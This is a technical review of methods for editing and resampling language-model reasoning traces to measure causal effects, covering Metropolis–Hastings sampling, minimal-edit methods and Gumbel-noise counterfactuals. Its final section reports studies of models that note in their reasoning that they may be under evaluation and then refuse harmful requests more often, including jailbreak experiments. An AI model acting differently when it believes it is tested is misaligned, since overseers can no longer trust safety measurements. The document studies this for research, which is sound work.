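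Bogdan and colleagues' comparison of outcome distributions avoids this problem because the model rewrites the text after the step whether the step is kept or changed. In Mahale's chain, resampling the rest gives the same average outcome with the irrelevant step kept or changed, so the step's total effect is correctly zero.

### Passages that fit the text on both sides

Keeping the suffix would be less of a problem if the new passage fitted the text before and after it. The probability that the model writes T and then R is P(T | c) · P(R | c, T). Dividing by the probability of R after any passage gives the distribution of T given both sides:

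$$P(T\mid c,R)=\frac{P(T\mid c)\,P(R\mid c,T)}{\sum_{T'}P(T'\mid c)\,P(R\mid c,T')}$$

The denominator is the same for every T, so a passage's probability given the prefix and suffix is proportional to its probability given the prefix alone, multiplied by the probability of the suffix given the prefix and the passage.

For a small example, suppose the model has only four options for sentence 2 of the pens trace, and R is the exact text of the discount line:

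| Sentence 2 | Probability given the prefix | Probability of the suffix after it | Probability given both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| "They can order together, so the discount applies." | 50% | 20% | 55% |
| "Together they reach ten, so they get 10% off." | 40% | 20% | 44% |
| "I should check whether they count as one order." | 8% | 2% | 0.9% |
| "But they are two customers, so neither order reaches ten." | 2% | 0.02% | 0.002% |

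The probability of the denial falls from 1 in 50 to about 1 in 45,000. The model may still return to the discount after the denial, but it would usually write a reason for returning to it first.

The sum in the denominator runs over every possible passage, so nobody can calculate it for real text. The Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard way to sample from a distribution known only up to a constant, does not need it:

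1. Start with the original passage as the current one.
2. Have the model write a new passage T′ from the prefix.
3. Calculate the probability of the old suffix after T′ and after the current passage T.
4. Accept T′ with probability α, given below, and otherwise keep T.
5. Repeat from step 2 many times.

In general, the acceptance probability depends on how likely the two passages are under the target distribution and how often the sampler proposes each. Here the proposals come from P(T | c), which is also a factor in the target, so it cancels:

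$$\alpha=\min\left(1,\ \frac{P(T'\mid c)\,P(R\mid c,T')\,P(T\mid c)}{P(T\mid c)\,P(R\mid c,T)\,P(T'\mid c)}\right)=\min\left(1,\ \frac{P(R\mid c,T')}{P(R\mid c,T)}\right)$$

From the original sentence, the sampler always accepts the paraphrase, and it accepts the denial once in a thousand proposals. Scoring the suffix is fairly quick, because the model can process existing text in parallel instead of writing it token by token. The cancellation works only if the proposals and the target use the same temperature and top-p. An experimenter who wants only denials can reject all other proposals, and the sampler then draws from the denials that fit the text before and after them.

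If the original traces came from the model and the new passages are drawn this way, the edited traces have exactly the same distribution as the model's own. They are therefore as plausible as possible at every position, including those after the edit.

Other work uses parts of this approach for different purposes. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026) derives a similar cancellation for single tokens in diffusion language models, which do not have to write text from left to right. *BayesPrompt* (2026) keeps an answer fixed and searches for natural prompts that could have led to it. It changes the prompt one token at a time and draws some proposals from a reverse model, which is trained to predict text from the text that follows it. For traces, a reverse model could propose passages that already fit the suffix, but the acceptance formula would then need a correction.

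Two papers with the same main title sample whole traces and do not keep the text that follows a change. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) picks a random position, has a model rewrite everything from there, and accepts or rejects the complete result. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026) more often picks positions where the model's uncertainty has just risen. The probability of picking a position then depends on the current text, so it no longer cancels out of the acceptance probability. The same would be true if an experimenter used the current trace to choose which passage to edit next.

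### Why a good fit favours small changes

The model wrote the original suffix after the original sentence. Most replacements that make this suffix likely lead the model to continue in the same way, and these have little effect on the answer.

Suppose each replacement T leads the model to calculate the discount, and so to answer 32.40 euros, with probability θ. If the experimenter selects replacements by how likely they make a discount calculation, each one has a weight proportional to its θ. The average of θ among the selected replacements is then

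$$\frac{E[\theta^2]}{E[\theta]}=E[\theta]+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\theta)}{E[\theta]}$$

This is higher than the ordinary average whenever the replacements differ in θ. Suppose half of them are paraphrases with θ at 80%, the same as the original sentence, and half are denials with θ at 35%. Without selection, the average is 57.5%, so replacing the sentence lowers the share of discounted answers by 22.5 points. Selection raises the average to 66.3% and shrinks the measured effect to 13.7 points. This happens even if the model writes a fresh suffix for each selected replacement, because selection has already removed many of the replacements with large effects.

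Requiring the exact wording of a long suffix is much stricter. If a replacement lowers the log-probability of each suffix token by 0.01 nats on average, a 1,000-token suffix loses 10 nats, and the sampler accepts the replacement about once in 22,000 proposals. The sampler may therefore produce only paraphrases in a long trace.

Asking only for denials doesn't solve the problem, because the sampler is more likely to pick denials that are compatible with the discount calculation. For example, "A shop might count them as two customers, but they could order together" contains a denial and then withdraws it.

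A replacement passage that fits the text on both sides can still show which details of the original could have been different without disturbing what came next. For example, an experimenter could use such replacements to test whether an agent's final action depends on the exact wording of its finished reasoning. But they are a poor way to test whether a step determined the course of that reasoning.

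### Measuring how much of the trace survives

Comparisons between methods depend on how trace retention is defined. The simplest measure is the share of the original tokens that remain in the same order, which requires aligning the original and edited traces. Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one trace into the other. A third measure is the position of the first change, because the edit cannot affect the text before it. If an experimenter edits sentence 14 of a 144-sentence trace and resamples the rest, only the first 13 sentences, or 9%, are certain to remain.

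Alignment can overstate retention, because two texts on the same subject share many words by chance. After the denial, a new ending such as "The total is 36 euros" keeps four of the five words in the original last line but gives a different answer. Two unedited rollouts from the same prefix provide a baseline. If they share 40% of their words, an edited trace that also shares 40% with the original shows no retention beyond chance.

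The table below lists retention, plausibility and effect size for edits to the pens trace. It repeats three replacements from the earlier example and adds the self-contradictory edit. The probabilities and effects are invented. The trace has 33 words, and retention here counts a fully rewritten sentence as lost.

| Replacement for sentence 2 | Surprisal given the prefix | Words kept with the old suffix | Fall in the suffix's log-probability | Fall in 32.40 answers with a new suffix |
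|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Together they reach ten, so they get 10% off." | 0.9 | 76% | 0 | 0 points |
| "I should check whether they count as one order." | 2.5 | 76% | 2.3 | 15 points |
| "But they are two customers, so neither order reaches ten." | 3.9 | 76% | 6.9 | 45 points |
| "They can order together, so the discount does not apply." | 14 | 97% | 3.0 | 20 points |

The edit that keeps the most words is the least plausible given the prefix, and a surprisal cutoff of 5 would exclude it. Limiting the fall in the suffix's log-probability to 7 nats still allows the denial. With a limit of 2.5 nats, the largest effect among the remaining edits is 15 points, and with a limit of 1 nat, only the paraphrase is left. Replacing the suffix makes this limit unnecessary, so the denial is allowed again, but then only sentence 1, which contains 39% of the words, is certain to remain.

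The limit on effects can be exact. Suppose a replacement lowers the log-probability of every suffix that leads to answer A by at most δ. Adding up the probabilities of all these suffixes gives

$$P(A\mid c,T)\ \ge\ e^{-\delta}\,P(A\mid c,S_i)$$

If δ is 0.1, an answer that occurred in 80% of rollouts must still occur in at least 72%. A test on one suffix doesn't guarantee this, though it does favor edits that keep the answer likely.

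Rewriting only the parts that depend on the edit would change the least text. This is possible in formal problems, where each step lists the facts it uses and the rule it applies. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) inserts an error into such a proof and recalculates the later steps from the altered facts, so the result is coherent but wrong. Ordinary reasoning has no such list. A sentence about the discount may depend on the plan to order together for its content, its confident tone or both.

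### Methods that look for the smallest edit

Several recent methods aim for minimal edits, but they differ in what they minimise and how they treat the text after the edit. Small edits are often easier to produce than plausible ones.

*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) repairs failed runs of AI agents. For each step, a language model proposes up to three small corrections, and the method tests whether any of them turns failure into success. It runs the resulting code for programming tasks, and uses a language model to predict or grade the outcome for mathematics and web research. The method changes one step and recalculates what follows, so it measures a total effect, but it records only whether at least one correction worked.

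Among the successful corrections, the method selects the one with the highest minimality score. With x as the tokens of the original step, y as those of the correction, L as the longer of the two lengths, and m as the number of positions with the same token in both, the score is

$$\frac{m}{L}\left(1-\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{|x|-|y|}{L}\right)$$

If we count words instead of tokens, changing "can" to "cannot" in "They can order together, so the discount applies" scores 0.875. Adding "Perhaps" at the beginning scores zero because it moves every later word one place. Edit distance would count one change in each case. As printed, the length term has no absolute value, so it also favours longer corrections. For steps with several successful corrections, the score and edit distance selected the same one 88% of the time, but only 58% of the time on the medical research tasks.

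*CausalFlow* repaired 42.7% of 1,299 failed runs. The repaired steps scored between 0.79 and 0.87 on average, depending on the task. On programming problems, it repaired 41.2% of failures with a score of 0.82, while a method that revises the whole solution repaired 80.3% with a score of 0.68. Removing the minimality ranking made the edits larger but hardly changed the repair rate, as one would expect, because the ranking applies only to corrections that already worked.

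Another weakness of the proposals as experimental edits is that the model writing them sees the correct answer, though it is told not to use it directly. When the model did not see the answer, the success rate per proposal fell by 21 percentage points on a set of difficult search questions. At least on those questions, some corrections probably relied on information the agent did not have, so the agent might never have written them itself.

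Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2025), in *Inducing Faithfulness in Structured Reasoning via Counterfactual Sensitivity*, train a model to make edits that break a reasoning trace. They keep the rest of the trace and compare the answer distributions before and after. The editor's reward for a set of edits a is

$$r_{\text{validity}}+0.1\cdot\mathrm{KL}-0.05\cdot|a|$$

The first term is 1 if the edit makes a correct trace invalid and 0 otherwise, KL is the divergence between the two answer distributions, and |a| is the length of the edit. Once the trace is invalid, lengthening the edit by one unit increases the reward only if it raises the KL divergence by more than 0.5 nats. The reward does not depend on how probable the edits are, although the paper describes them as plausible. Rewarding invalid steps and large effects also selects for unusual edits, so their average effect would overstate the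 effect of a typical change.

The purpose is to train a second model to change its answer when its reasoning is broken. On grade-school mathematics problems, this training raised the share of correct answers that changed after such an edit from 22.4% to 85.1%. In one example, the altered trace contains "20 + 8 = 12". An ordinary model still answers 12, but the trained model answers 28. Akter and colleagues take this as proof that the trained model depends on its reasoning. However, the edit changed the operator but left the old result, 12, in the trace, so it is hard to tell whether the ordinary model ignored the text or also relied on it.

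*Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (Yakovleva, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) makes the smallest changes, averaging fewer than two tokens. A program or GPT-5 finds the first place where a trace violates an instruction, such as to reason in Chinese, and proposes a replacement. If the model would still follow the first changed token with the same token as in the original trace, the edit grows one token at a time until the model diverges from that trace. The model then continues by itself, and the process repeats up to ten times.

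This method discards the suffix, so even a tiny edit can result in very low trace retention. The researchers train the model to make the replacement tokens more likely, using the tokens' average surprisal as the loss. This loss also serves as a plausibility score for each edit, but they don't use it to reject any edits. A separate penalty keeps the trained model's continuations close to the original model's, but it doesn't apply to the edits.

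The training results suggest that keeping most of a trace in the model's own words helps. With edits generated throughout training, Qwen3-32B's compliance rose from 13% to 97%, while its accuracy on olympiad problems fell from 61% to 59%. Training on complete traces from GPT-5 raised compliance to 92% but lowered olympiad accuracy to 43%.

Edits can also make small changes throughout a trace. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) used GPT-5 to change correct reasoning so that it implied the opposite answer, with negations and word swaps that preserved its style and length. The altered reasoning was not allowed to state the new answer, which left the tested model a chance to recover. Such a trace can be internally consistent and still contain several steps the tested model would hardly ever write.

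Another option is to drop the text after the edited step and make the model answer immediately. In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) slightly change the numbers in a step and measure how much the probability of the original answer falls. They repeat this after also changing the numbers in all the earlier steps, because unchanged earlier steps may contain enough information to make the step redundant. A step's score is the average size of the two effects. For Kimi-K2.6, more than 30% of steps in competition mathematics scored 0.005 or less. They call these steps decorative. But forcing an immediate answer leaves out any influence the step has through later steps, and the model may ignore a changed number because it is obviously wrong.

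| Method | Text after the edit | How it keeps edits small | Does it reject edits that are unlikely under the tested model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonagiri and colleagues | Recalculated or predicted | Ranks successful corrections | No |
| Akter and colleagues | Mostly kept | Penalises length | No |
| Yakovleva and colleagues | Rewritten by the model | Replaces the first violation | No, although training uses the edit's surprisal |
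| *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* | Edited where necessary | Instructs GPT-5 | No |
| Zhao and colleagues | Dropped | Shifts numbers slightly | No |

Earlier work on text classifiers focused more on fluency. MiCE, by Ross, Marasović and Peters (2021), looked for the smallest edit that changed a classifier's decision, such as whether a film review was positive. It masked the words that mattered most to the classifier, had a language model fill the gaps, and searched for the smallest share of masked words that changed the decision. Ross and colleagues reported both edit distance and a fluency score from a language model. In the same year, Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues introduced Polyjuice, which generated specific types of variation on a sentence, such as negation or a changed quantity, and filtered out those to which another language model assigned a much lower probability than the original.

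In both cases, people wrote the text and the tested model only classified it, so general fluency was a reasonable standard. A reasoning trace, however, comes from the tested model, so a fluent edit can still be off-policy.

### Keeping the whole response and changing the prompt

In the extreme case, only the prompt changes and the entire response stays the same. Trace retention is then 100%, and the experimenter measures how the model's probabilities shift along the fixed text. *Making Reasoning Matter* (2024) used a simple version of this to separate two effects of the question on the answer. Changing the question while keeping the reasoning gives the direct effect, and the indirect effect comes through changes in the reasoning. Zaman and Srivastava compared the two effects for hints. They found that the indirect effect was larger more often when they measured how much the hint lowered the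 probabilities of the other options than when they measured how much it raised the probability of the hinted option.

*Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (Im, Oldfield and colleagues, 2026) extends the comparison to every token of a response. The researchers gave two open-weight models accounts of personal conflicts and asked whether the writer was in the wrong. In one version of the prompt, the user also suggested that the writer was. For a response to each version, they calculated the next-token distributions at every position under both prompts. To save computation, they compared only the most likely tokens.

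The suggestion lowered accuracy from 76.2 to 72.6% for Gemma-4-E4B and from 72.3 to 62.5% for an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. A keyword search followed by manual checks found that at least 4 of 500 Gemma responses and 113 of 500 DeepSeek responses mentioned the suggestion. The token-level comparison can reveal the suggestion's influence in the others. In one Gemma example, moving the model's internal states towards the version without the suggestion made the model more likely to write that it would "determine", rather than "choose", whether the writer was in the wrong.

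The researchers also looked for the positions through which the suggestion had its influence. Many were in the wording of the question or at line breaks, indentation and punctuation in the response. Replacing the internal states at the positions they found with those from the other prompt removed only 16.2% of the difference between the distributions for Gemma and 19.3% for DeepSeek, though this was at least twice the effect of replacing the states at the same number of random positions.

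Keeping a response fixed does not always lose the total effect. Let x be the original prompt, x̃ the changed one and y a response. The chain rule for KL divergence gives

$$\mathrm{KL}\bigl[P(y\mid\tilde x)\,\|\,P(y\mid x)\bigr]=E_{y\sim P(\cdot\mid\tilde x)}\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\bigl[p(\cdot\mid\tilde x,y_{<t})\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\bigr]$$

The divergence between the two distributions of complete responses equals the sum of the shifts at each token, averaged over many responses that the model wrote under the changed prompt. Small shifts can therefore add up to a large divergence, so an average of 0.01 nats per token comes to 20 nats over 2,000 tokens.

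The equation requires responses written under x̃. Im and colleagues also use responses written under the original prompt, and they average over tokens instead of summing, so their scores show where the prompt matters rather than its total effect. A single fixed response can't show what the model would have written after choosing a different word. If the suggestion makes the model more likely to write "guilty" than "upset" in the third sentence, a response containing "upset" shows that shift, but not the argument that would have followed "guilty".

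## Keeping the random draws fixed so that only the necessary words change

When a model rewrites the text after an edit, the sampler normally makes new random draws, so the new ending can differ from the old one because of the edit or by chance. In the pens example, 35% of rollouts answer 32.40 euros after the edit denying the discount. We can't tell from this rate whether a particular run that ended in 32.40 euros would still have done so after the edit if its random draws had stayed the same.

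*Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) follows the computer scientist Judea Pearl in treating interventions and counterfactuals as two levels of causal question. An intervention changes something and samples new outcomes, while a counterfactual is about how one particular outcome would have differed under the change. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with a model that says its favourite colour is blue, the colour of the sea. If someone changes "blue" to "purple" and samples again with new random draws, the model may thank the user and ask a question. With the original draws, it might write that purple is the colour of lavender, which changes only what the new colour requires.

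### Separating the model from the luck

Both groups use the Gumbel-max trick, a way of sampling that keeps the random part separate. At each position t, the sampler draws a number g for every token v in the vocabulary, adds it to the token's log-probability and picks the token with the highest total:

$$x_t=\arg\max_v\,\bigl[\ln P(v\mid q,x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})+g_{t,v}\bigr],\qquad g_{t,v}=-\ln(-\ln u_{t,v})$$

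Each u is a random number between 0 and 1. With this noise, called Gumbel noise, the sampler chooses each token with exactly the probability the model gives it, so the text has the same distribution as ordinary samples. An experimenter can save the random numbers and reuse them. After an edit, the model calculates new probabilities and the sampler combines them with the saved noise. No new randomness enters, so the same edit always leads to the same ending.

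Chatzi and colleagues save the state of the random number generator at each step and recreate the noise when they need it, because saving one number per vocabulary entry for every token would take a lot of memory. Reusing the original seed does not work, because generation restarts after the edit and the first new token would get the draws that belonged to the first token of the original response.

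### Why the first token survives half the time

Suppose a position has three possible tokens, and the original run chose the first. The edit changes their probabilities from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. A fresh sample would choose the first token again with probability 0.3, compared with 0.5 under shared noise.

The edit lowers the first token's total by ln 2 and raises the second token's by the same amount. The first token is therefore chosen again only if its original total was more than ln 4 (1.39) above the second token's and more than ln 2 (0.69) above the third's.

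To find out how often that happens, write w for e raised to minus the total. With Gumbel noise, w behaves like a waiting time with an exponential distribution, whose rate is the token's probability, and the shortest wait wins. When several such waits compete, each is the shortest with a probability equal to its rate divided by the sum of the rates. The first token wins both times if w₁ is shorter than w₂/4 and w₃/2, which have rates of 1.2 and 0.2. The probability of this is

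$$\frac{0.6}{0.6+1.2+0.2}=0.3$$

The original draw selects the first token with probability 0.6, so the token remains after the edit in 0.3/0.6, or half, of the runs that selected it.

A property called counterfactual stability gives the same answer more quickly. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, define it and prove that Gumbel noise has it. If token i won originally, token j can replace it only if the edit multiplied j's probability by a larger factor. To see why, write p for the old probabilities and p′ for the new ones:

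$$\ln p_i+g_i\ge \ln p_j+g_j \quad\text{and}\quad \ln p'_j+g_j\ge \ln p'_i+g_i \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{p'_j}{p_j}\ge\frac{p'_i}{p_i}$$

The first inequality describes i's original win and the second describes j's later one. Adding them cancels the noise.

In the example, the three factors are 0.5, 2 and 1. No run can switch to the first token, because its factor is the smallest. The 30% of runs that have the first token after the edit must therefore all come from the 60% that had it before, so again half of those runs keep it. A run that originally chose the second token always keeps it. The original and edited versions agree at this position in 68% of runs, compared with 37% for fresh sampling. No way of sharing the noise could raise this above 70%.

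### Recovering the noise from finished text

Often nobody saved the noise. Ravfogel and colleagues show how to draw noise that could have produced an existing text. For each token:

1. Draw the winning total from the standard Gumbel distribution. Its size doesn't depend on which token won.
2. For every other token, draw a total from a Gumbel distribution shifted by the token's log-probability, allowing only values below the winning total.
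3. Subtract each token's log-probability from its total. What remains is the noise.

For the three tokens above, one such draw might look like this:

| Token | Total before the edit | Recovered noise | Total after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 | 1.01 | −0.19 |
| Second | −0.40 | 0.80 | 0.29 |
| Third | −1.90 | 0.40 | −1.90 |

The first token's original lead over the second was 0.90, less than the 1.39 it needed, so the second token is chosen instead. Another draw of the noise could have given the first token a larger lead. Saved noise gives a single ending, but many lists of noise fit the same text, so an experimenter who recovers the noise from the text has to repeat the recovery to see how the ending varies.

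This works best when the tested model wrote the text. If the text contains a word with a probability of 0.001, the recovered noise has to add about 6.9, the natural logarithm of 1,000, to that word's score to make up for it. That bonus can bring the word back after the edit even if it is still just as unlikely. A sentence written by a person in the original trace could therefore affect the new ending.

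McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026), in *Gumbel Machine*, had a related problem when they recovered noise from student writing to produce improved versions close to the originals. The noise didn't work well until they trained the model on such writing, to which it had previously assigned low probability. They also replayed the noise at a twentieth to a tenth of its strength. This is equivalent to sampling at a temperature of 0.05 to 0.1, so the results are less varied than the model's usual text. With a trained model, replaying the noise raised similarity to the original essays from 0.22 to 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1, but agreement with the intended score fell from 0.61 to 0.40. On shorter summaries, both changes were much smaller.

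### How much of the text stayed the same

Chatzi and colleagues tested reusing the original random draws on two models with 8 billion parameters, Llama 3 and Ministral. In one example, Llama wrote a story about Captain Lyra's search for a magical island, and the researchers changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence. With fresh draws, the story diverged within a few words. With the original draws, the whole next sentence stayed the same, but the plot changed after that. Lyra had reached for gold and lost everything, while Maeve wished for her lost love and got him back.

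The name slightly shifted the model's probabilities, which changed one word, and every later word then depended on a different text. Nothing about the name itself requires a happier ending. Another edit, deleting "trusty" from the description of the ship, changed only the last few words of the story.

In a larger test, they took responses to 2,000 user questions and replaced one token in each, once in the first half and once in the second. They sampled the replacements from the model with the original token excluded, so the edits were fairly plausible. For both models, the text after the edit stayed closer to the original with shared noise than with fresh draws. This was also true with top-p sampling, which can break the stability guarantee because it may exclude a token even if its probability has risen.

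The method can also show effects on individuals that a comparison of groups would miss. Llama generated 114 fictional people with incomes, and the median income was the same for men and women. When the researchers changed each person's recorded sex and reused the same noise, most men's incomes stayed the same or fell, while most women's stayed the same or rose.

Ravfogel and colleagues used the method to look for side effects of changing the model itself. They had GPT2-XL and Llama 3 continue 500 Wikipedia sentences from their first five words, recovered the noise, and replayed it in altered versions of the same models. The changes included instruction tuning, steering towards honesty or a particular gender, and MEMIT, a technique for changing a single fact in a model's weights. One MEMIT edit changed the Louvre's location to Rome, and another changed the koala's to New Zealand.

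Most Wikipedia sentences have nothing to do with these facts, so a precise edit should leave them unchanged. MEMIT came closest, with a normalized edit distance of 10 to 15%. In five randomly chosen examples for each altered model, the two MEMIT edits left four sentences unchanged, while honesty steering changed all five. In one of MEMIT's failures, the koala edit changed a moth's native range from Mexico and Central America to Switzerland and Italy.

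MEMIT was less precise on sentences about the Louvre. Of 75 new versions, 54.6% put the museum in Rome, and the rest still had it in Paris. Other details changed too. In one sentence, the founder changed from Bernard le Gendre to Pope Hadrian, and the date from 1308 to 1108. Popes are associated with Rome, so this may come from an association within the model rather than a separate fault of the edit.

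### Few uses on reasoning so far

Researchers have rarely kept the random draws fixed when editing written reasoning traces. Macar and colleagues, for example, use fresh draws. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) fixes the randomness it cannot remove, but it changes internal states rather than text.

For many experiments on traces, shared noise would not change the expected result, because the outcome distribution after an edit, averaged over many original runs, is the same as with fresh draws. In the example with three tokens, the first token still appears in 30% of all edited runs, and shared noise only changes which original runs lead to it. Shared noise does affect measures that compare texts in pairs, such as how often two answers differ. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) found that pairwise comparisons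 can rank several models differently when the models share their noise.

The main benefit for measuring average effects is greater precision. If ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of paired runs, the variance of the measured difference is

$$\mathrm{Var}_{\text{shared}}=(1-\rho)\,\mathrm{Var}_{\text{fresh}}$$

Surio, Engel and colleagues (2026) use this to train agents that reason and search for information in *Same Luck, Different Choice*. They replace one turn of a finished run (some reasoning and a search query or answer) with another turn sampled from the model, then regenerate the rest of the run with the original noise. The difference in the final score indicates how much the original turn helped.

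They checked these estimates against 128 rollouts for each of 1,036 decisions. For decisions that mattered, shared noise gave the wrong direction 6.9% of the time, compared with 21.7% for a similar method with fresh draws. The correlation averaged 0.57, so the variance fell by more than half. It was highest, at 0.72, for decisions with almost no effect, because the edited run usually went the same way as the original. For the largest effects, it was only 0.21. In the pens example, where the effect is 45 percentage points, a correlation of 0.21 would narrow the margin of error only from 12 points to 11.

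This is the closest application to reasoning traces so far, but it is meant for training. It assigns credit to a whole turn, so it can't separate the effect of the reasoning from that of the query that follows.

### When the noise no longer matches the words

Each list of noise is tied to a position in the text. Suppose the original ending was "The total is 32.40 euros" and the new one begins "So the total". The noise that favoured "total" as the second word now applies to the choice after "So", where "total" is unlikely. The noise for every later word is also misaligned by one position. The result is still a proper sample from the model, but it resembles the original no more than a fresh draw would.

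An edit that changes the length of a passage need not misalign the noise with the text that follows, because the experimenter can restart the original noise at the first token after the edit. The noise does become misaligned when the model itself writes an extra word. Surio and colleagues therefore number the noise by turn, line and position within the line, so that the texts match up again at the next line. When they used a single seed for the whole run, the correlation fell from 0.57 to 0.29. An experimenter could number the noise in a reasoning trace by sentence, but an added "Wait, let me check" would still shift the numbering of every later sentence.

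Long traces are also difficult because small changes add up. Surio and colleagues prove that if an edit changes the next-token distribution by at most ε at each of L positions, measured in total variation (the share of probability that moves), the two endings are identical with a probability of at least

$$\left(\frac{1-\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}\right)^L$$

With ε at 1%, this guarantees a 67% chance of an identical ending over 20 tokens, but only about a 2-in-a-billion chance over 1,000 tokens. The actual chance can be much higher, since a model gives many of its tokens a probability close to 1.

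### Other samplers, other counterfactuals

A more basic problem is that the model's probabilities don't determine how the sampler should use its noise. Another common method, inverse transform sampling, puts the vocabulary in a fixed order, draws one random number between 0 and 1, and picks the token at which the running sum of probabilities passes that number. The table shows what happens to runs that originally chose the first of the three tokens.

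| Sampler | Keeps the first token | Switches to the second | Switches to the third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel noise | 50% | 46% | 4% |
| One number, order first–second–third | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| One number, order first–third–second | 50% | 33% | 17% |
| Fresh draw | 30% | 60% | 10% |

All of these samplers produce any given text with the same probability, so we couldn't tell from any amount of ordinary output which counterfactual is right. The shared-noise samplers all keep the first token half the time, which is the maximum here, but a contrived sampler could replace it every time. When Chatzi and colleagues tried inverse transform sampling on Llama, the new endings were closer to the originals than fresh samples were, but less close than with Gumbel noise.

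Ravfogel and colleagues defend their choice of Gumbel noise with a uniqueness result. If a sampler chooses among more than two tokens by adding independent noise from the same distribution to each token's log-probability, only Gumbel noise reproduces the model's probabilities. But samplers don't have to add noise this way. In *Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms*, Lorberbom, Maddison and colleagues (2021) instead train the mechanism to make estimates of an effect as precise as possible.

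Stability is not always the right requirement either. Haugh and Singal (2022), in *Counterfactual Analysis in Dynamic Latent State Models*, give the example of a treatment that experts know can't make any patient worse. A stable model may still allow a patient to do worse with the treatment than without it. They argue that stability must be justified by knowledge of the subject. It is unclear what would justify it for the words in a reasoning trace.

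*Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) recommends calculating a range instead of choosing one noise model. In the earlier example, the run's answer of 32.40 euros has a probability of 80% with the original sentence and 35% after the denial. Between 15% and 35% of all runs must therefore give that answer in both cases. So the chance that this run would have kept its answer could be from 19% (15/80) to 44% (35/80).

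Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, questions whether researchers need the noise. If we regard the model's choices as truly random, running it again after a change shows what might have happened. Gumbel noise adds a preference for outcomes close to the original. Beckers considers this preference useful for some purposes but harmful for explanations, which often depend on finding a small change that leads to a very different output. In the three-token example, the first token changes in 70% of fresh draws but in only 50% of runs with shared noise.

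This objection matters less for average effects, since those stay the same, but it is hard to avoid for a statement about a single run. Such a statement is about that run only if the sampler used the assumed mechanism and someone saved its draws. Otherwise it is about an imagined sampler with the same probabilities.

The method also needs the next-token probabilities and control over sampling, so it doesn't work with most closed models. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) proposes keeping high-level features of the text consistent instead of individual tokens. This requires no access to the model beyond sampling, but it takes several samples and a set of features, either defined by hand or found automatically.

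Shared noise does not make the edit itself plausible. If an experimenter inserts "Eight and four make thirteen pens", the model may still correct the sum, and the old noise will only influence the wording of the correction. Surio and colleagues avoid this by sampling the replacement turn from the model with fresh noise and reusing the old noise only for what follows. An experimenter could do the same with a sentence in a trace.

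## A test case: removing remarks about being evaluated

Language models sometimes write in their reasoning that they may be taking a test. This worries people who run safety tests, because a test is only useful if the model behaves roughly the same way with real users. If such a remark makes a model more likely to refuse a harmful request, the test overstates the model's safety. Researchers have studied whether these remarks have that effect by adding them to reasoning traces and removing them.

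Two studies disagree about whether a model's remarks about being evaluated affect its answers. In May 2026, Aranguri and Bloom, of the interpretability company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), reported in *Verbalized Eval Awareness Inflates Measured Safety* that such remarks make models score as safer than they otherwise would. Another study from about the same time, of eight open-weight models, found that adding or removing the remarks hardly changed the models' answers. Both studies included Kimi K2.5, so the choice of models can't fully explain the disagreement.

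### Remarks that models write by themselves

Some of the evidence comes from unedited responses. Aranguri and Bloom sampled responses on about 19 benchmarks and had a language model look for remarks about being evaluated. According to *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3*, which reused their method, 3 to 6% of responses contained such a remark, and in these the model refused harmful requests 3 to 18 percentage points more often than in the rest. Even if the remarks caused that whole difference, removing them all would lower the overall refusal rate by only about one point, since 6% of 18 points is 1.1. The effect could be larger where remarks are common. UK AISI reports a rate of over 80% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in some alignment tests, where an 18-point effect would change the result by more than 14 points.

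The difference may also come from the prompts. Suppose a model refuses one request 90% of the time and mentions testing in half of its responses. It refuses another request 30% of the time and never mentions testing. With equal numbers of responses to each request, the refusal rate is 90% with a remark and 50% without, even though the remark has no effect. Comparing responses to the same prompt avoids this problem. In *The prompt is the tell, not the reasoning trace*, a 22-point effect that had seemed to come from remarks disappeared in a pre-registered repeat on new prompts. However, whether people had labelled a prompt as a test predicted refusal in six models.

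### Adding a remark

The largest effect comes from fixed text. *Evaluation Faking* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) started the reasoning of 17 models with a fixed passage indicating that they were being evaluated. The models then responded to harmful requests wrapped in a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around safety training. The share of safe responses rose by 33 percentage points on average, and QwQ-32B's rose from 9% to 98%.

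Fan and colleagues compared reasoning containing this passage with unedited reasoning, so part of the rise could come from having any fixed text there. Like the prepared text that steered models away from blackmail, the passage shows that a strong statement can change behaviour, but not that the passing remarks models write themselves have the same effect.

The researchers who tested eight models included a control. They inserted either a remark about evaluation or an unrelated sentence about the model's own thinking, at the start of the trace or about a third of the way through. They used 500 items each on safety, alignment, moral dilemmas and political opinions, and measured shifts with Cohen's omega:

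$$\omega=\sqrt{\sum_k\frac{(p'_k-p_k)^2}{p_k}}$$

Here p and p′ are the shares of each kind of answer in the two conditions. For remarks inserted a third of the way through, ω was at most 0.06 on every benchmark. If two answers are equally common, an ω of 0.06 is a shift of 3 percentage points.

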